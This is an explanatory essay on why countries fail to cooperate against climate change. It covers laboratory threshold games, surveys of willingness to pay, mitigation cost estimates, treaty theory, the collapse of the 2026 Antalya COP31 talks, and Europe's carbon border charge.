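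If the threshold is instead equally likely to be any number from 100 to 200 chips, each extra chip in that range has only a 1 in 100 chance of preventing the loss. That chance is worth €0.15 to the buyer, so with the usual €0.05, a chip that costs €1 brings the buyer €0.20 and the whole group €2. Each player would end up with €30 if the group bought all 200 chips and €16 if it bought none, but each gains by letting the others pay. Free riding returns, even though the average threshold and the size of the loss are unchanged.

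The students behaved much as this reasoning suggests. With a threshold of 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the loss, and in each of the other two, a single player bought far fewer chips than promised. When the size of the loss was uncertain, between €10 and €20, all ten groups succeeded. Even the smallest possible loss was more than the €6 a fair share cost, so players had the same reason to pay. But when the threshold was uncertain, groups bought an average of 77 chips, about half as many as with a known threshold, and every group suffered the loss. The same happened when both the threshold and the loss were uncertain.

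The players with an uncertain threshold had proposed higher targets, averaging 166 chips. They pledged about 158 in total but bought half of that. When the threshold was known, 98 percent of players bought at least as many chips as they had pledged.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then asked how much uncertainty destroys cooperation. In their model, cooperation can last only if the range is narrower than the loss divided by the buyer's net cost for one more chip. Here the limit is 15 divided by 0.95, or about 16 chips.

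| Threshold | What one more €1 chip is worth to its buyer near the threshold | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the 145 to 155 case, the six groups that did not contribute enough to be certain of avoiding the loss still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding it. In the 140 to 160 case, every group suffered the loss. The results change at the point where a chip becomes worth less to its buyer than it costs. The results for the narrowest and widest cases match those of 2012 exactly and probably come from the same groups, so the new evidence is in the three cases between them.

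If this pattern holds outside the laboratory, better science could greatly reduce the uncertainty without changing anyone's behaviour. One estimate that Barrett and Dannenberg cite puts the threshold for losing the polar ice sheets between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and a temperature limit in a treaty doesn't narrow that range. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026) adds that misinformation can also create doubt about a threshold, and lists the spread of AI among the problems that may have this structure. Someone who wanted to prevent cooperation could do so by increasing that doubt, without convincing people that there was no danger, since widening the range from 10 chips to 20 was enough in the chip game.

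*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews the experiments and concludes that people contribute more when they know a dangerous threshold exists, even if they don't know exactly where it is, than when they face only gradual damage.

### From students to governments

Experiments like these can isolate a cause, which the history of climate policy can't. Barrett and Dannenberg changed only the range of possible thresholds in the game, so the uncertainty must have caused the collapse in buying.

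These experiments can't show how much uncertainty real countries could tolerate, because that depends on the size of the loss. In the model, cooperation could have lasted even with a range of 100 to 200 if each student had stood to lose more than €95 instead of €15. The experiments couldn't test this, because the students had been given only €31. Countries might well face losses that are much larger relative to the cost of preventing them, but we can't infer from the 16-chip limit whether they do.

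Low stakes may also make people look more generous than they are. In Weimann and colleagues' games, giving everything in a round cost a student less than €1.20. The students also decided alone, within an hour or two, about money they had received that day, whereas a government decides for millions of people over decades, and the people who pay may not be the ones who benefit.

The largest gap is that, in all these games, the players are nearly identical and every one of them gains if the group succeeds. None is in the position of the four firms that a clean-air law would ruin. The experiments can therefore compare free riding with failed coordination, but they can't test blocking by concentrated interests.

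### A willing majority that thinks it is a minority

What governments can do also depends on what their citizens will accept. For *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (2024), Andre and colleagues used the Gallup World Poll to interview nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries in 2021 and 2022. They asked whether people would give 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming. Worldwide, 69 percent said yes, and another 6 percent would give a smaller amount. A majority said yes in 114 of the 125 countries. In the richest fifth of countries, 62 percent said yes, compared with 78 percent in the poorest fifth.

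The interviewers also asked people to guess how many of 100 others in their country would give 1 percent. The average guess was 43, which is 26 below the actual figure. The average guess was too low in all 125 countries.

A mistake like this can stop a willing majority from acting. Imagine a town of 100 people in which 69 would pay for a flood wall if they expected at least half the town to pay. If each of them thinks that only 43 others would, none of them pays. Each then sees that nobody is paying and takes that as proof they were right. Publishing the true number could be enough to get the wall built, without fines or any change in what people want.

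Some of the survey data fit this explanation. For each percentage point higher that people guessed the share of others willing to pay, they were 0.46 points more likely to say they would pay themselves. If higher guesses make people more willing, correcting the whole 26-point error would raise willingness by about 12 points. But willingness could instead shape the guess, since people who would pay may assume that others are like them. The survey also asked for a yes or no with no condition about what others do, so it can't show how many people would pay only if others did.

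The more basic objection is that people can say yes to an interviewer without having to pay. In a separate American sample of about 2,000 people, Andre and colleagues found that those who said they would give 1 percent donated 43 percent more to a climate charity when real money was involved. This suggests that the question is a useful measure of who cares more, but it doesn't show that 69 percent of people would pay 1 percent of their income every month.

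The objection also applies to the gap in beliefs, because the "actual" figure of 69 percent is only what people say they would do. If a respondent guessed 43 percent because they expected many others to say yes and then not pay, the guess may predict behaviour better than the survey result does. In that case, publishing the 69 percent figure would raise people's hopes only until payments came due and many people didn't pay.

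## What limiting climate change would cost, and what each country would gain by paying

Many economists think a serious effort against climate change would cost close to the 1 percent of income in the Gallup survey. *Cutting Emissions, Securing Energy* (Black, Benedek and colleagues, 2025), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff paper, estimates the cost at about 0.7 percent of the G20's output in 2035 if warming peaks at 1.85°C above preindustrial levels. The paper's country results leave out the United States, which had announced that it would withdraw from the Paris Agreement, so the G20 figure probably leaves it out too.

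The 1.85°C path needs policies as strong as a worldwide charge of about $125 per tonne of emissions by 2035. The average charge today is $5.

| Path | World emissions in 2035 compared with 2019 | Carbon price |
|---|---|---|
| Present policies | 9% higher | $5 (today) |
| Peak of 2°C | 20% lower | About $75 in 2035 |
| Peak of 1.85°C | 30% lower | About $125 in 2035 |
| Peak of 1.7°C | 47% lower | More than $200 in 2035 |

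### What the 0.7 percent counts

Under a carbon price of $125 a tonne, a firm cuts every tonne of emissions that it can avoid for less than $125 and pays the charge on the rest. So $125 is the abatement cost (the cost of cutting emissions by one tonne) of the last and most expensive cut, and earlier cuts cost less. If the cost rises in a straight line from zero, the average cut costs $62.50.

Emissions in 2035 would have to be about 21 billion tonnes lower than under present policies. At $62.50 a tonne, the cuts would cost roughly $1.3 trillion a year, or 0.9 percent of world output if the world economy grows by 3 percent a year until then. The IMF's much more detailed model produces a similar estimate.

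The 0.7 percent includes the extra yearly cost of cleaner equipment and fuels, minus any savings on energy, plus the value of what people give up, such as car trips they would have liked to make. It excludes the carbon charge itself, because that money goes to governments, which can return it to taxpayers. It also excludes the climate damage avoided and the benefits of cleaner air. The effect on GDP can differ from this figure because it depends on investment and trade.

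The figure is the cost if each country makes its cheapest cuts first. Suppose a power station can cut a tonne of emissions for $30 and a cement works can cut one for $200. A rule that makes each cut one tonne costs $230, while cutting both tonnes at the power station costs $60. Real climate policies often resemble that rule, so they would cost more than the model's estimate. But Black and colleagues warn that their model may miss new technologies that a very large price rise would encourage.

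Delay would also raise the cost. Returning to 1.5°C after overshooting it would require removing carbon dioxide from the air. Machines that do this now cost $90 to $600 per tonne removed, and Black and colleagues estimate that using them would cost between $1 trillion and $21 trillion a year at the peak, or 0.9 to 19 percent of the world's 2024 output.

### Higher and lower estimates

The Stern Review, which the economist Nicholas Stern wrote for the British government in 2006, put the cost of stabilising greenhouse gases at about 1 percent of world output a year by 2050. It put the cost of doing nothing at 5 percent or more. In its last full assessment, in 2022, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reported that limiting warming to 2°C would make world output 1.3 to 2.7 percent lower in 2050 than it would otherwise be. For 1.5°C, the range was 2.6 to 4.2 percent. The economy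 would at least double between 2020 and 2050 in the 2°C scenarios, so even with a 2.7 percent loss, the world would reach the same level of output only about 14 months later.

The upper end of the IPCC's range is six times the IMF figure. A stricter target and a later date explain part of the gap, and an assumption about investment explains another part. *Comparing economic impacts of net-zero transition with climate damage uncertainties* (Hartvig, Simo and colleagues, 2025) examines this assumption by running two models of the same plan to reach net-zero emissions by 2050. In one model, the economy already uses its resources fully, so money for clean energy is taken from other productive investment, and output falls in most countries. In the other, banks can create new credit and idle resources come into use, and China's output is 3 percent higher in 2035 than under current policies. Most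 of the models behind the IPCC's figures are of the first kind.

The same assumption explains how some economists conclude that climate policy would cost nothing. In the modelling for the OECD's *Accelerated climate action can deliver strong economic benefits*, stronger policies leave world output 0.20 percent higher in 2035. The restrictions alone would lower output by 0.38 percent. Energy savings add back 0.17 percent, and the other 0.41 percent or so comes from extra investment and returning carbon revenue to taxpayers. If that investment displaced other spending, much of the gain would disappear.

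Even a cheap transition can be unpopular at first. In *The macroeconomic effects and monetary policy implications of climate mitigation policies* (2026), the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks, modelled the first ten years of meeting current national targets. It found that output would fall slightly and inflation would rise by up to 0.2 percentage points in the euro area and 0.5 points in oil-exporting countries. These estimates assume that people expect the policies, and they leave out the benefits of a cooler climate. Meeting the Paris Agreement's temperature goals would take much deeper emissions cuts and could have substantially larger effects.

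These estimates support the claim that limiting peak warming to about 2°C would have a modest cost for the world as a whole, but that claim is harder to defend for 1.5°C.

### Who would pay

Under the IMF's illustrative targets, rich countries would make deeper cuts than poor ones and would generally pay a larger share of their output. Many countries would also benefit immediately, because burning less coal and diesel reduces deaths from air pollution, and less driving reduces congestion. Black and colleagues found that these local benefits were larger than the cost of the cuts in many emerging economies.

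Such a country would gain by cutting emissions even if climate change didn't exist, so free riding can't explain why it doesn't cut them. But the comparison may overstate the benefits of climate policy, because a government could remove much of the soot with filters on chimneys and exhaust pipes, without burning less coal or diesel. Also, the people who breathe the cleaner air are often not the coal miners who lose their jobs.

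But states that depend on fuel exports would lose income. On the 1.85°C path, government revenue from fuel would fall by more than 3 percent of GDP a year by 2035 in countries such as Libya, Kuwait, Qatar and the Republic of Congo. In one of the two models that Hartvig and colleagues used, Saudi Arabia's output is more than 10 percent lower in 2050 because of lost exports. In the other, its output is lower only after 2040. Russia has another reason to resist, since some studies predict that a warmer climate would raise its output.

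Some exporters could make up the lost revenue by ending fuel subsidies. In 10 of the 14 that Black and colleagues examined, the government spent more on these subsidies in 2024 than it would lose in revenue in 2035. But ending them would raise fuel prices for citizens. Black and colleagues also suggest that rich importers make a kind of side payment by buying fuel from vulnerable exporters above the market price in return for economic reforms.

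### What a country gains by acting alone

The social cost of carbon is the worldwide damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. The part that falls on one country is its domestic cost of carbon. A government that cares only about its own people should cut emissions until avoiding the next tonne would cost as much as the damage that tonne would do at home.

Bilal and Känzig (2025), in *Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay For Itself?*, write this rule as

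*C*′(*D*) = −*Y*′(*T*) × *S*′(*E*)

Here *D* is the share of its emissions that the country has cut, and *C*′(*D*) is the cost of cutting one more tonne. On the right, *S*′(*E*) is the warming that one more tonne causes, and −*Y*′(*T*) is the output the country loses for each extra degree. A world government would use the same rule but add up every country's losses, so it would always cut more.

Conventional damage estimates imply a free-rider problem. Using these estimates, Bilal and Känzig put the domestic cost of carbon, which is the damage a tonne does to one economy, at $22 for the United States and $28 for the European Union. In their companion paper, the same method gives a social cost, which is the damage to the whole world, of $149 a tonne. The world would therefore gain if the United States spent $125 to avoid a tonne, but the United States would get back only $22.

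Using their own, much larger damage estimates, Bilal and Känzig estimate that each tonne emitted costs the United States $226 and the European Union $216. The worldwide cost is $1,367, so about a sixth of the damage falls on the United States. By Olson's condition, the United States therefore gains by paying alone for any cut whose worldwide benefit is more than six times its cost. Most of the cuts it could make now meet that condition.

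To find out how many, they first reduced the $22 to $18 and the $226 to $182, because the cuts would happen gradually. They then compared these values with a curve of American abatement costs up to 2050. Even with no climate damage, it would pay to cut 23 percent of emissions. Conventional damages raise this to 30 percent, and their own estimate raises it to 86 percent. The result for the European Union is 84 percent, but this assumes that cuts cost the same there as in the United States.

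If they are right, free riding cannot explain inaction by the largest economies. The United States would gain by going well beyond the $125 a tonne that the 1.85°C path requires, even if no other country did anything. The explanation would have to be domestic, such as resistance from firms that would lose.

Free riding could still explain the behaviour of smaller countries. Even on the high estimate, a country that suffers 1 percent of the world's damage would have a domestic cost of about $14 a tonne. Bilal and Känzig first published their damage estimates in 2024, so a government that held back before then may have relied on figures nearer $22, which made waiting for others look sensible. The gains also arrive over many decades, while a government may care mostly about the next election.

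On either set of damage estimates, the United States and the European Union would gain almost the same amount from each tonne of emissions cut. A difference in gains therefore can't explain why the European Union set a steep target for 2035 while the United States announced that it would leave the Paris Agreement.

### The dispute over the $226

The large figure is from Bilal and Känzig (2024). *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* estimates that a permanent rise of 1°C lowers world output by more than 20 percent, compared with 1 to 3 percent using the conventional method. Most earlier studies measured how a country's output changes in years when that country is unusually warm. They compared countries within the same year, which removes anything that affects all of them at once. Bilal and Känzig instead looked at years when the whole planet was unusually warm.

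They attribute the gap to extreme weather. Droughts, storms and heavy rain depend more on warm oceans and moist air around the globe than on the temperature in any one country. In their analysis, the separate effects of heat, drought, wind and rain add up to about half of the total.

The drawback is that a single global series can't exclude the effects of a worldwide recession or oil crisis as easily as a comparison of many countries can. For this reason, Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues (2025) left the estimate out of their review, *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States*. Bilal and Känzig tried to address the problem by controlling for recessions, oil prices and interest rates.

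The swings in temperature are also small. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *When Activist Research Contradicts the Consensus*, a year about 0.1°C above the trend is followed six years later by output about 1.2 percent lower, and this result depends on an unusual way of removing the trend. Bilal and Känzig report the same result when they remove the trend in other ways or leave out El Niño, the Pacific warming that causes many of the swings. Critics dispute the El Niño finding for the data since 1960, which are the basis for the main damage estimate. A longer series back to 1860 seems more robust, but it covers only 43 countries and leaves out many of the hottest.

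The estimate may also seem implausible, because it implies that output per person would be more than 20 percent higher today if the world had not warmed since 1960. Bilal and Känzig answer that the warming came in small steps, so its effects were hard to distinguish from the economy's ordinary ups and downs.

Their 95 percent confidence interval for the social cost of carbon runs from $399 to $2,015 a tonne, around a central estimate that they have since revised to $1,207. One sixth of that range is roughly $66 to $333, but the true range for the United States is probably wider, because the estimate of the effect on North America is less precise than the estimate for the world.

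The dispute was still open in 2026. Bilal and Känzig published the paper that year in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, a leading economics journal. But Pielke, a strong critic of this whole line of research, describes in *Cargo Cult Climate Economics* a 2026 replication of three influential damage studies, including theirs, in which a few unusual observations drove the results. A journal has also withdrawn another prominent study of the same general kind, by Kotz and colleagues, as AEI's *The paper that breaks climate economics* points out. The EDHEC Climate Institute takes the more moderate view that the global method is useful for testing whether the older one misses shocks that hit everyone, but too coarse to show which places suffer most.

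The domestic cost could be well above $22 even if we reject the $226 estimate. Kopits and colleagues, most of whom work at the US Environmental Protection Agency, reran several conventional studies with a common set of assumptions about growth and climate. They found a domestic cost of $10 to $65 for a tonne emitted in 2030. Adding deaths from heat and wildfire smoke raised the range to $46–$99, and many other kinds of damage are still missing. The table combines their figures with Bilal and Känzig's cost curve. The entries marked "roughly" assume that the curve is straight between its published points.

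| Damage counted | Domestic cost per tonne, United States | Share of emissions worth cutting alone by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 23% |
| Conventional, Bilal and Känzig | $22 | 30% |
| Lost output, Kopits and colleagues | $10–65 | Roughly 27–46% |
| Lost output and some deaths, Kopits and colleagues | $46–99 | Roughly 40–58% |
| Global temperature, Bilal and Känzig | $226 | 86% |

The estimates in the middle rows seem the safest to use for now. They suggest that the United States would gain by cutting around half of its emissions even if no other country cut its own, and that free riding could explain a failure to cut more than that.

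### Cuts that pay for themselves

The first row of the table shows the effect of cheaper clean energy. Solar and wind power cost 80 to 90 percent less than in 2010. Black and colleagues report that in 2024, new solar projects were on average 41 percent cheaper than the cheapest fossil-fuel alternative, and onshore wind projects were 53 percent cheaper. The price of lithium-ion batteries, which can store solar power for the evening, fell 20 percent that year. The cost curve behind the table dates from 2021, so the share of cuts that pay for themselves may now be larger than 23 percent.

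Once cutting emissions saves a country money, it has no reason to wait for others. In the hundred-party example, everyone would contribute without a treaty or a penalty if the net cost of contributing fell below the 0.05 that the contributor gets back. Research that makes clean energy cheaper can therefore reduce emissions even in countries that would never agree to limit them.

The effect is already visible in electricity. Black and colleagues expect renewables to supply 47 percent of the G20's power by 2030 without any new climate policy, up from 37 percent in 2024. But power stations produce only 27 percent of the world's greenhouse gases, and clean steel and cement still cost more than the ordinary kind. A grid that relies heavily on sun and wind also needs storage and new power lines. In many developing countries, high interest rates make solar farms expensive to build, since almost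 all of the cost is upfront. Partly because of these obstacles, world emissions would still rise by 9 percent by 2035 under present policies.

Taking carbon dioxide directly from the air is among the most expensive options, at more than $240 a tonne. By Bilal and Känzig's estimates, even the United States would gain less than that, $226 for each tonne removed, although the world as a whole would gain more than five times the cost.

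## Climate treaties from Kyoto to the Antalya summit

If each country cuts emissions only as far as its own gain justifies, the world cuts too little. Governments have tried to fix this with treaties since 1992. No authority can make a state sign or comply, so a climate treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) modelled such treaties and concluded that they can do little when many countries share the resource.

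### How many countries would stay in

In a world of ten identical countries, suppose each tonne of emissions that one country cuts would save every country $10 in climate damage, or $100 in all. The first tonne would cost a country almost nothing to cut, but the cost of each further tonne would rise steadily, reaching $10 after a million tonnes and $20 after two million.

A country acting alone cuts 1 million tonnes, because any further tonne would cost more than the $10 it saves at home. Treaty members also count one another's savings, so two members each cut until a further tonne costs $20, three until it costs $30, and all ten until it costs $100. The table shows a member's net gain, which is the damage it avoids minus what it spends. The last column assumes that when a country leaves, the remaining members reduce their cuts to the level for a treaty of the new size.

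| Members | Cut by each member | Net gain of a member | Its net gain if it left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 million tonnes | $100 million | $95 million |
| 3 | 3 million tonnes | $115 million | $115 million |
| 4 | 4 million tonnes | $140 million | $155 million |
| 10 | 10 million tonnes | $500 million | $815 million |

A country loses by leaving a treaty of two and gains nothing by leaving a treaty of three. In a treaty of four, a country that leaves saves $75 million on its own cuts and suffers only $60 million more damage. With *k* members, a country gains 5(*k* − 1)(*k* − 3) million dollars by leaving, which is positive for every treaty with more than three members.

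In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) used a model of this kind and found the same limit of two or three countries. The limit doesn't depend on the total number of countries or on how much damage a tonne of emissions does. Ten countries could form five separate pairs, but the average carbon price would then be only a fifth of the efficient price.

In a world of three such countries, the treaty would include all of them and raise each country's net gain from $25 million to $45 million. In a world of 100, full cooperation would raise each country's net gain from $995 million to $50 billion. But the stable treaty would still have three members and capture about 0.1 percent of the possible gain, so treaties achieve the least when countries would gain the most from cooperating.

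The 21 parties in the earlier example of free riding solved this problem by agreeing to stop paying as soon as anyone left. States would find it hard to make that threat believable. If one of the ten countries left, the other nine would each net $415 million by carrying on together but only $95 million by giving up, and the country thinking of leaving can work that out. Barrett's second model, which lets countries punish one another over many rounds but rules out punishments they would rather renegotiate than carry out, gives an equally pessimistic result.

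### Asking for less

A treaty can keep all its members if it requires little of them. Suppose ten countries must each make the same fixed cut in emissions, and the others keep making theirs if one country leaves.

| Cut required of each country | Cost of the last tonne | Net gain of each if all comply | Extra gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tonnes | $10 | $95 million | None |
| 2 million tonnes | $20 | $180 million | $5 million |
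| 5 million tonnes | $50 | $375 million | $80 million |
| 10 million tonnes | $100 | $500 million | $405 million |

Some embarrassment or a little lost goodwill might be enough to hold countries to a cut of 2 million tonnes, which would nearly double everyone's net gain. But holding them to the full cut would take a penalty about 80 times as large.

Real countries differ in size and can pay one another, which makes larger treaties possible. Kolstad (2014) mentions some exceptions but describes the theoretical work since Barrett as mostly pessimistic. Barrett also reviewed existing treaties and, according to Nordhaus, found very few that had led countries to do much more for a global public good than they would have done anyway. Those few relied on penalties outside the treaty's subject, such as the trade restrictions in the ozone treaty.

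### Binding limits, then voluntary pledges

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on industrialised countries' emissions for 2008 to 2012, averaging about 5 percent below 1990 levels. Developing countries, including China, had no limits. The United States signed but never ratified the treaty, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol, but its emissions rose far above its limit. Kyoto's main penalty for exceeding a limit was a tighter limit in the next period, which a country could avoid by refusing a new limit or by leaving the treaty. Canada left in December 2012. Japan, Russia and New Zealand stayed in but accepted no limits for 2013 to 2020. The amendment that set the new limits came into force on 31 December 2020, the day they expired.

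Every country that stayed bound by its first Kyoto limit met it, some by buying credits from abroad. But some limits were easy to meet. Russia's, for example, was well above its actual emissions because its industry had collapsed after 1990. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, called Kyoto's limits too generous but argued that tightening them would achieve nothing unless a treaty could also enforce participation and compliance.

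By contrast, nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, which lets each country set its own target and imposes no penalty for missing it. Business Standard's *COP30 Falls Short* (2025) reports that only 120 of 196 countries had updated their plans by the end of the 2025 climate conference in Belém, Brazil, and puts the likely warming at roughly 2.5°C. World emissions reached a new high in 2024, and present policies would leave them far above the IMF staff paper's 2°C path in 2035.

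The Kyoto Protocol covered fewer countries than the Paris Agreement, whose commitments are broad but shallow, much as the theory predicts. Keohane and Victor (2016), in *Cooperation and discord in global climate policy*, also describe the record so far as shallow coordination and say that effective cuts need deep cooperation. They see no small group of countries that could solve the problem for everybody, since China and the United States together produced only about a third of net emissions.

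The theory explains the American withdrawals less well. The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. A free rider has little reason to leave an agreement that has no penalties, because it can stay in and do nothing. Each reversal followed a change of party in the White House, while the damage climate change does to the United States stayed much the same.

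### What happened in Antalya

The countries that belong to the 1992 climate convention meet every year at a conference called a COP. The 31st, in Antalya, Turkey, opened on 9 November 2026 and ended on 22 November, two days late, without its planned overall decision.

Turkey and Australia, which ran the conference together, had proposed an "Antalya Pact". According to Das (2026), in *COP31 ends with no major deal*, the final draft reaffirmed the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C and set targets for electricity to supply 35 percent of the energy people use by 2035 and for capturing billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide. It did not explicitly mention the transition away from fossil fuels that countries had agreed on in Dubai in 2023. At least 32 countries rejected the draft, including the 27 members of the European Union (EU), Britain and several countries that are very vulnerable to climate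 change, according to Carbon Brief's *Media reaction* (2026).

There are at least three accounts of who was to blame:

- **Oil exporters.** Chris Bowen, the Australian minister in charge of the negotiations, said that Saudi Arabia had demanded the removal of any words about fossil fuels, which the EU and others would not give up, as Goodfellow (2026), in *The COP We Need #7*, reports. The EU blamed Russia as well as Saudi Arabia, according to Kurmelovs (2026), in *Global Leaders Fail to Agree on a Path Forward on Climate Change*.
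- **The EU's insistence on the wording.** The head of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, argued that producers had been willing to accept the draft, which recalled the whole Dubai decision without repeating the disputed words. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, say that many developing countries would also have adopted it. They were writing for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, and their account of the private meetings relies on unnamed sources.
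- **Rich countries' refusal to pay.** The African Group, which represents 54 countries, complained that the draft promised to triple funding for adaptation by 2035 without giving a baseline or an amount. An earlier proposal for at least $120 billion a year had disappeared from the text. Keating (2026), in *Why UN climate talks collapsed this weekend*, thinks that the EU took a hard line on finance and that this backfired.

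These accounts are compatible, because the EU blocked a text that left out fossil fuels and Saudi Arabia would have blocked one that named them. More climate finance might have won the EU some African allies, but Saudi Arabia could still have vetoed the text. Saudi Arabia fits the description of a concentrated interest because its income depends on oil. Climate finance is partly a side payment, and its donors also face a free-rider problem.

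Some objectors wanted more than the missing words. Goodfellow (2026) reports in *The COP We Need #6* that the Marshall Islands opposed the draft's emphasis on carbon capture, which it thought would help the oil and gas industry, and complained that its partners had come "with empty hands".

It is hard to tell how much support the EU had. Around 130 countries had backed a letter asking for the outcome to reflect the Dubai commitment, and some news reports misreported this as 130 countries blocking the pact. The COP Observatory's *Who gets to explain a failure?* (2026) points out that far fewer objected in the hall and that signing a letter is easy for a delegation. Chatterjee and Kung count more than 100 developing countries in groups that did not support the EU's demand. Fewer than 200 countries take part in the talks, so dozens must appear in both counts.

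### Would majority voting have helped?

Countries have never agreed on a voting rule for these conferences, so they take decisions by consensus. The chair has occasionally overruled a lone objector, as Mexico did with Bolivia in 2010, but could hardly overrule 32 countries. A text therefore has to satisfy both the least willing countries and the most demanding ones, which may be impossible.

Before the closing session, Panama demanded that a simple majority decide when consensus is impossible. Papua New Guinea and Mexico have formally proposed changing the rules, but the conference set their proposal aside on its first day (Goodfellow, *The COP we need*, 2026). After the talks collapsed, the UN climate body promised closer advice to host countries and more diplomacy between summits. These reforms do not end the consensus rule (The Straits Times, *UN climate body sets out reforms after collapse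 of COP31 talks*, 2026).

A majority vote might well have passed the draft that Panama and the EU rejected. If Chatterjee and Kung are right about how many countries were ready to adopt it, the 32 would have lost. A vote on a different draft could have gone the other way, depending on how many of the 130 signatories actually supported what they had signed.

A vote in Antalya would have changed the wording of the summit's decisions more than it changed emissions, because a government that loses a vote still decides its own energy policy. As Nordhaus points out, countries have to consent before an international agreement binds them. For the same reason, the collapse mattered less than some headlines suggested. Countries adopted many separate decisions, so Carbon Brief says it is incorrect that the summit produced no agreement. Countries also postponed several items to the next conference, including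 the programme for deeper emissions cuts and the question of how to take decisions.

About 80 countries went ahead without the rest and signed up to the 35 percent electricity target, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). A group like this doesn't need anyone else's consent, but it can't make its members keep their commitments or bind the countries that stay out.

### Charging outsiders at the border

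When a country leaves a climate treaty, the remaining members can punish it by cutting their own emissions less, but that hurts every member. Nordhaus calls this an internal penalty. An external penalty uses something unrelated to the shared good, such as trade, and falls mainly on the country that left.

In the climate club Nordhaus proposed, members agree on a minimum carbon price, for example $25 a tonne, which they can reach with a tax or tradable permits. They put the same percentage tariff on all imports from countries outside the club. Nordhaus found that without penalties, no stable group of countries made more than minimal emissions cuts. When he added the tariff, his simulations produced a large, stable club that made deep cuts. A fairly low tariff was enough to attract most countries as long as the carbon price was no higher than $50 a tonne.

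The table of fixed cuts shows why a moderate price makes this easier. If the ten countries set a price of $50 instead of the efficient $100, they still get 69 percent of the possible gain from cooperating, and the penalty needed to keep a country from leaving falls from more than $405 million to just over $80 million.

Starting the club is harder than keeping it going. Suppose each member's tariff costs an outsider $10 million. A country outside a club of nine loses $90 million, which is more than the $80 million it saves by staying out, so it joins. A country outside a club of one loses only $10 million, so it stays out. Everyone joining and nobody joining are therefore both stable outcomes, which is still an improvement on free riding. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, similarly conclude that linking trade to a public good produces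 a coordination game at best.

Outsiders may also retaliate with their own tariffs, which this arithmetic leaves out. Barrett warned in 2008 that trade restrictions strong enough to work might lack credibility and legitimacy. He preferred to break the problem into separate but linked agreements, for example on individual gases.

### Europe's carbon charge

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which took full effect in January 2026, is the closest existing thing to a climate club. It covers imports of cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must buy certificates for the carbon dioxide released in making these goods, at the price that European factories pay for emission permits. They can deduct any carbon price that the producer has already paid at home.

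That deduction gives other governments a reason to charge for carbon themselves. Suppose that making a tonne of steel releases 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide and the European carbon price is $80 a tonne. If the exporting country has no carbon price, Europe collects the full $160. If the country charges $30 a tonne, its own treasury collects $60 and Europe collects the remaining $100. The steelmaker pays the same total on steel it sells to Europe in both cases.

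Several countries have moved to create or expand carbon markets since the EU adopted the border charge in 2023. Brazil passed a law for a national carbon market in December 2024, and Turkey did the same in July 2025. China extended its market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025. These governments knew the charge was coming, but they had other reasons too, and China's market dates from 2021, so we can't credit the charge with all of these changes.

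The charge has had little time to work. Importers start buying certificates for their 2026 goods only in 2027. Until 2034, they also get a discount to match the free permits that European factories still receive. Any effect so far has come mostly from what governments and companies expect to pay later.

Russia challenged the charge at the World Trade Organization in 2025. Developing countries raised "unilateral trade measures" of this kind at the Belém conference, as ECIU's *COP30* describes, and complained about the charge again in Antalya. The charge moves money from exporters, many of them in poorer countries, to a rich importer, while those countries are asking for climate finance, which would move money the other way. The charge may therefore make a treaty harder to agree on, even if it leads more countries to put a price on carbon.

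The charge also leaves out most of the world's emissions. It doesn't apply to cars, clothes or food, or to anything a country sells at home or outside Europe. If a country emits 500 million tonnes a year and 5 million of those come from making covered goods for Europe, the charge affects 1 percent of its emissions. An exporter can reduce that share further by sending its cleanest steel to Europe and selling the rest elsewhere. Nordhaus's tariff would apply to all of a country's exports to the club until the country had its own carbon price.

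### Is the conflict between countries or inside them?

Clubs and border charges are meant to stop countries from free riding on each other. Aklin and Mildenberger think conflict inside countries explains climate policy better than free riding does, and they worry that governments may be designing institutions for the wrong problem. They argue that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do or whether a treaty deals with free riding.

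As Kennard and Schnakenberg objected, free-riding governments could behave in just this way. In Nordhaus's model, a country that cares only about itself sets a carbon price of

τ = θ × γ

where θ is its share of world output and γ is the social cost of carbon. Neither depends on what other countries do or on whether there is a treaty. Aklin and Mildenberger acknowledge part of this themselves, since they say that free riding and domestic conflict often predict the same behaviour.

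But the formula also predicts how much each country will do, which is easier to check. The free-riding price averages about 12 percent of the efficient price worldwide. If a tonne does $149 of damage, the conventional estimate given earlier, the average price should be about $18. The IMF paper puts the actual average at $5.

The differences between countries fit the formula even worse. Sweden produces about half a percent of world output, so the formula gives it a carbon price of less than $1 a tonne, yet it taxes carbon at more than $100. The United States would be justified in charging about $22 on the conventional estimate of its own damage, but it has no national carbon price. Carbon prices are an imperfect measure of effort, because governments also use regulations and subsidies, and Sweden has exempted some industries from the full tax. Even so, the gaps are large and in opposite directions.

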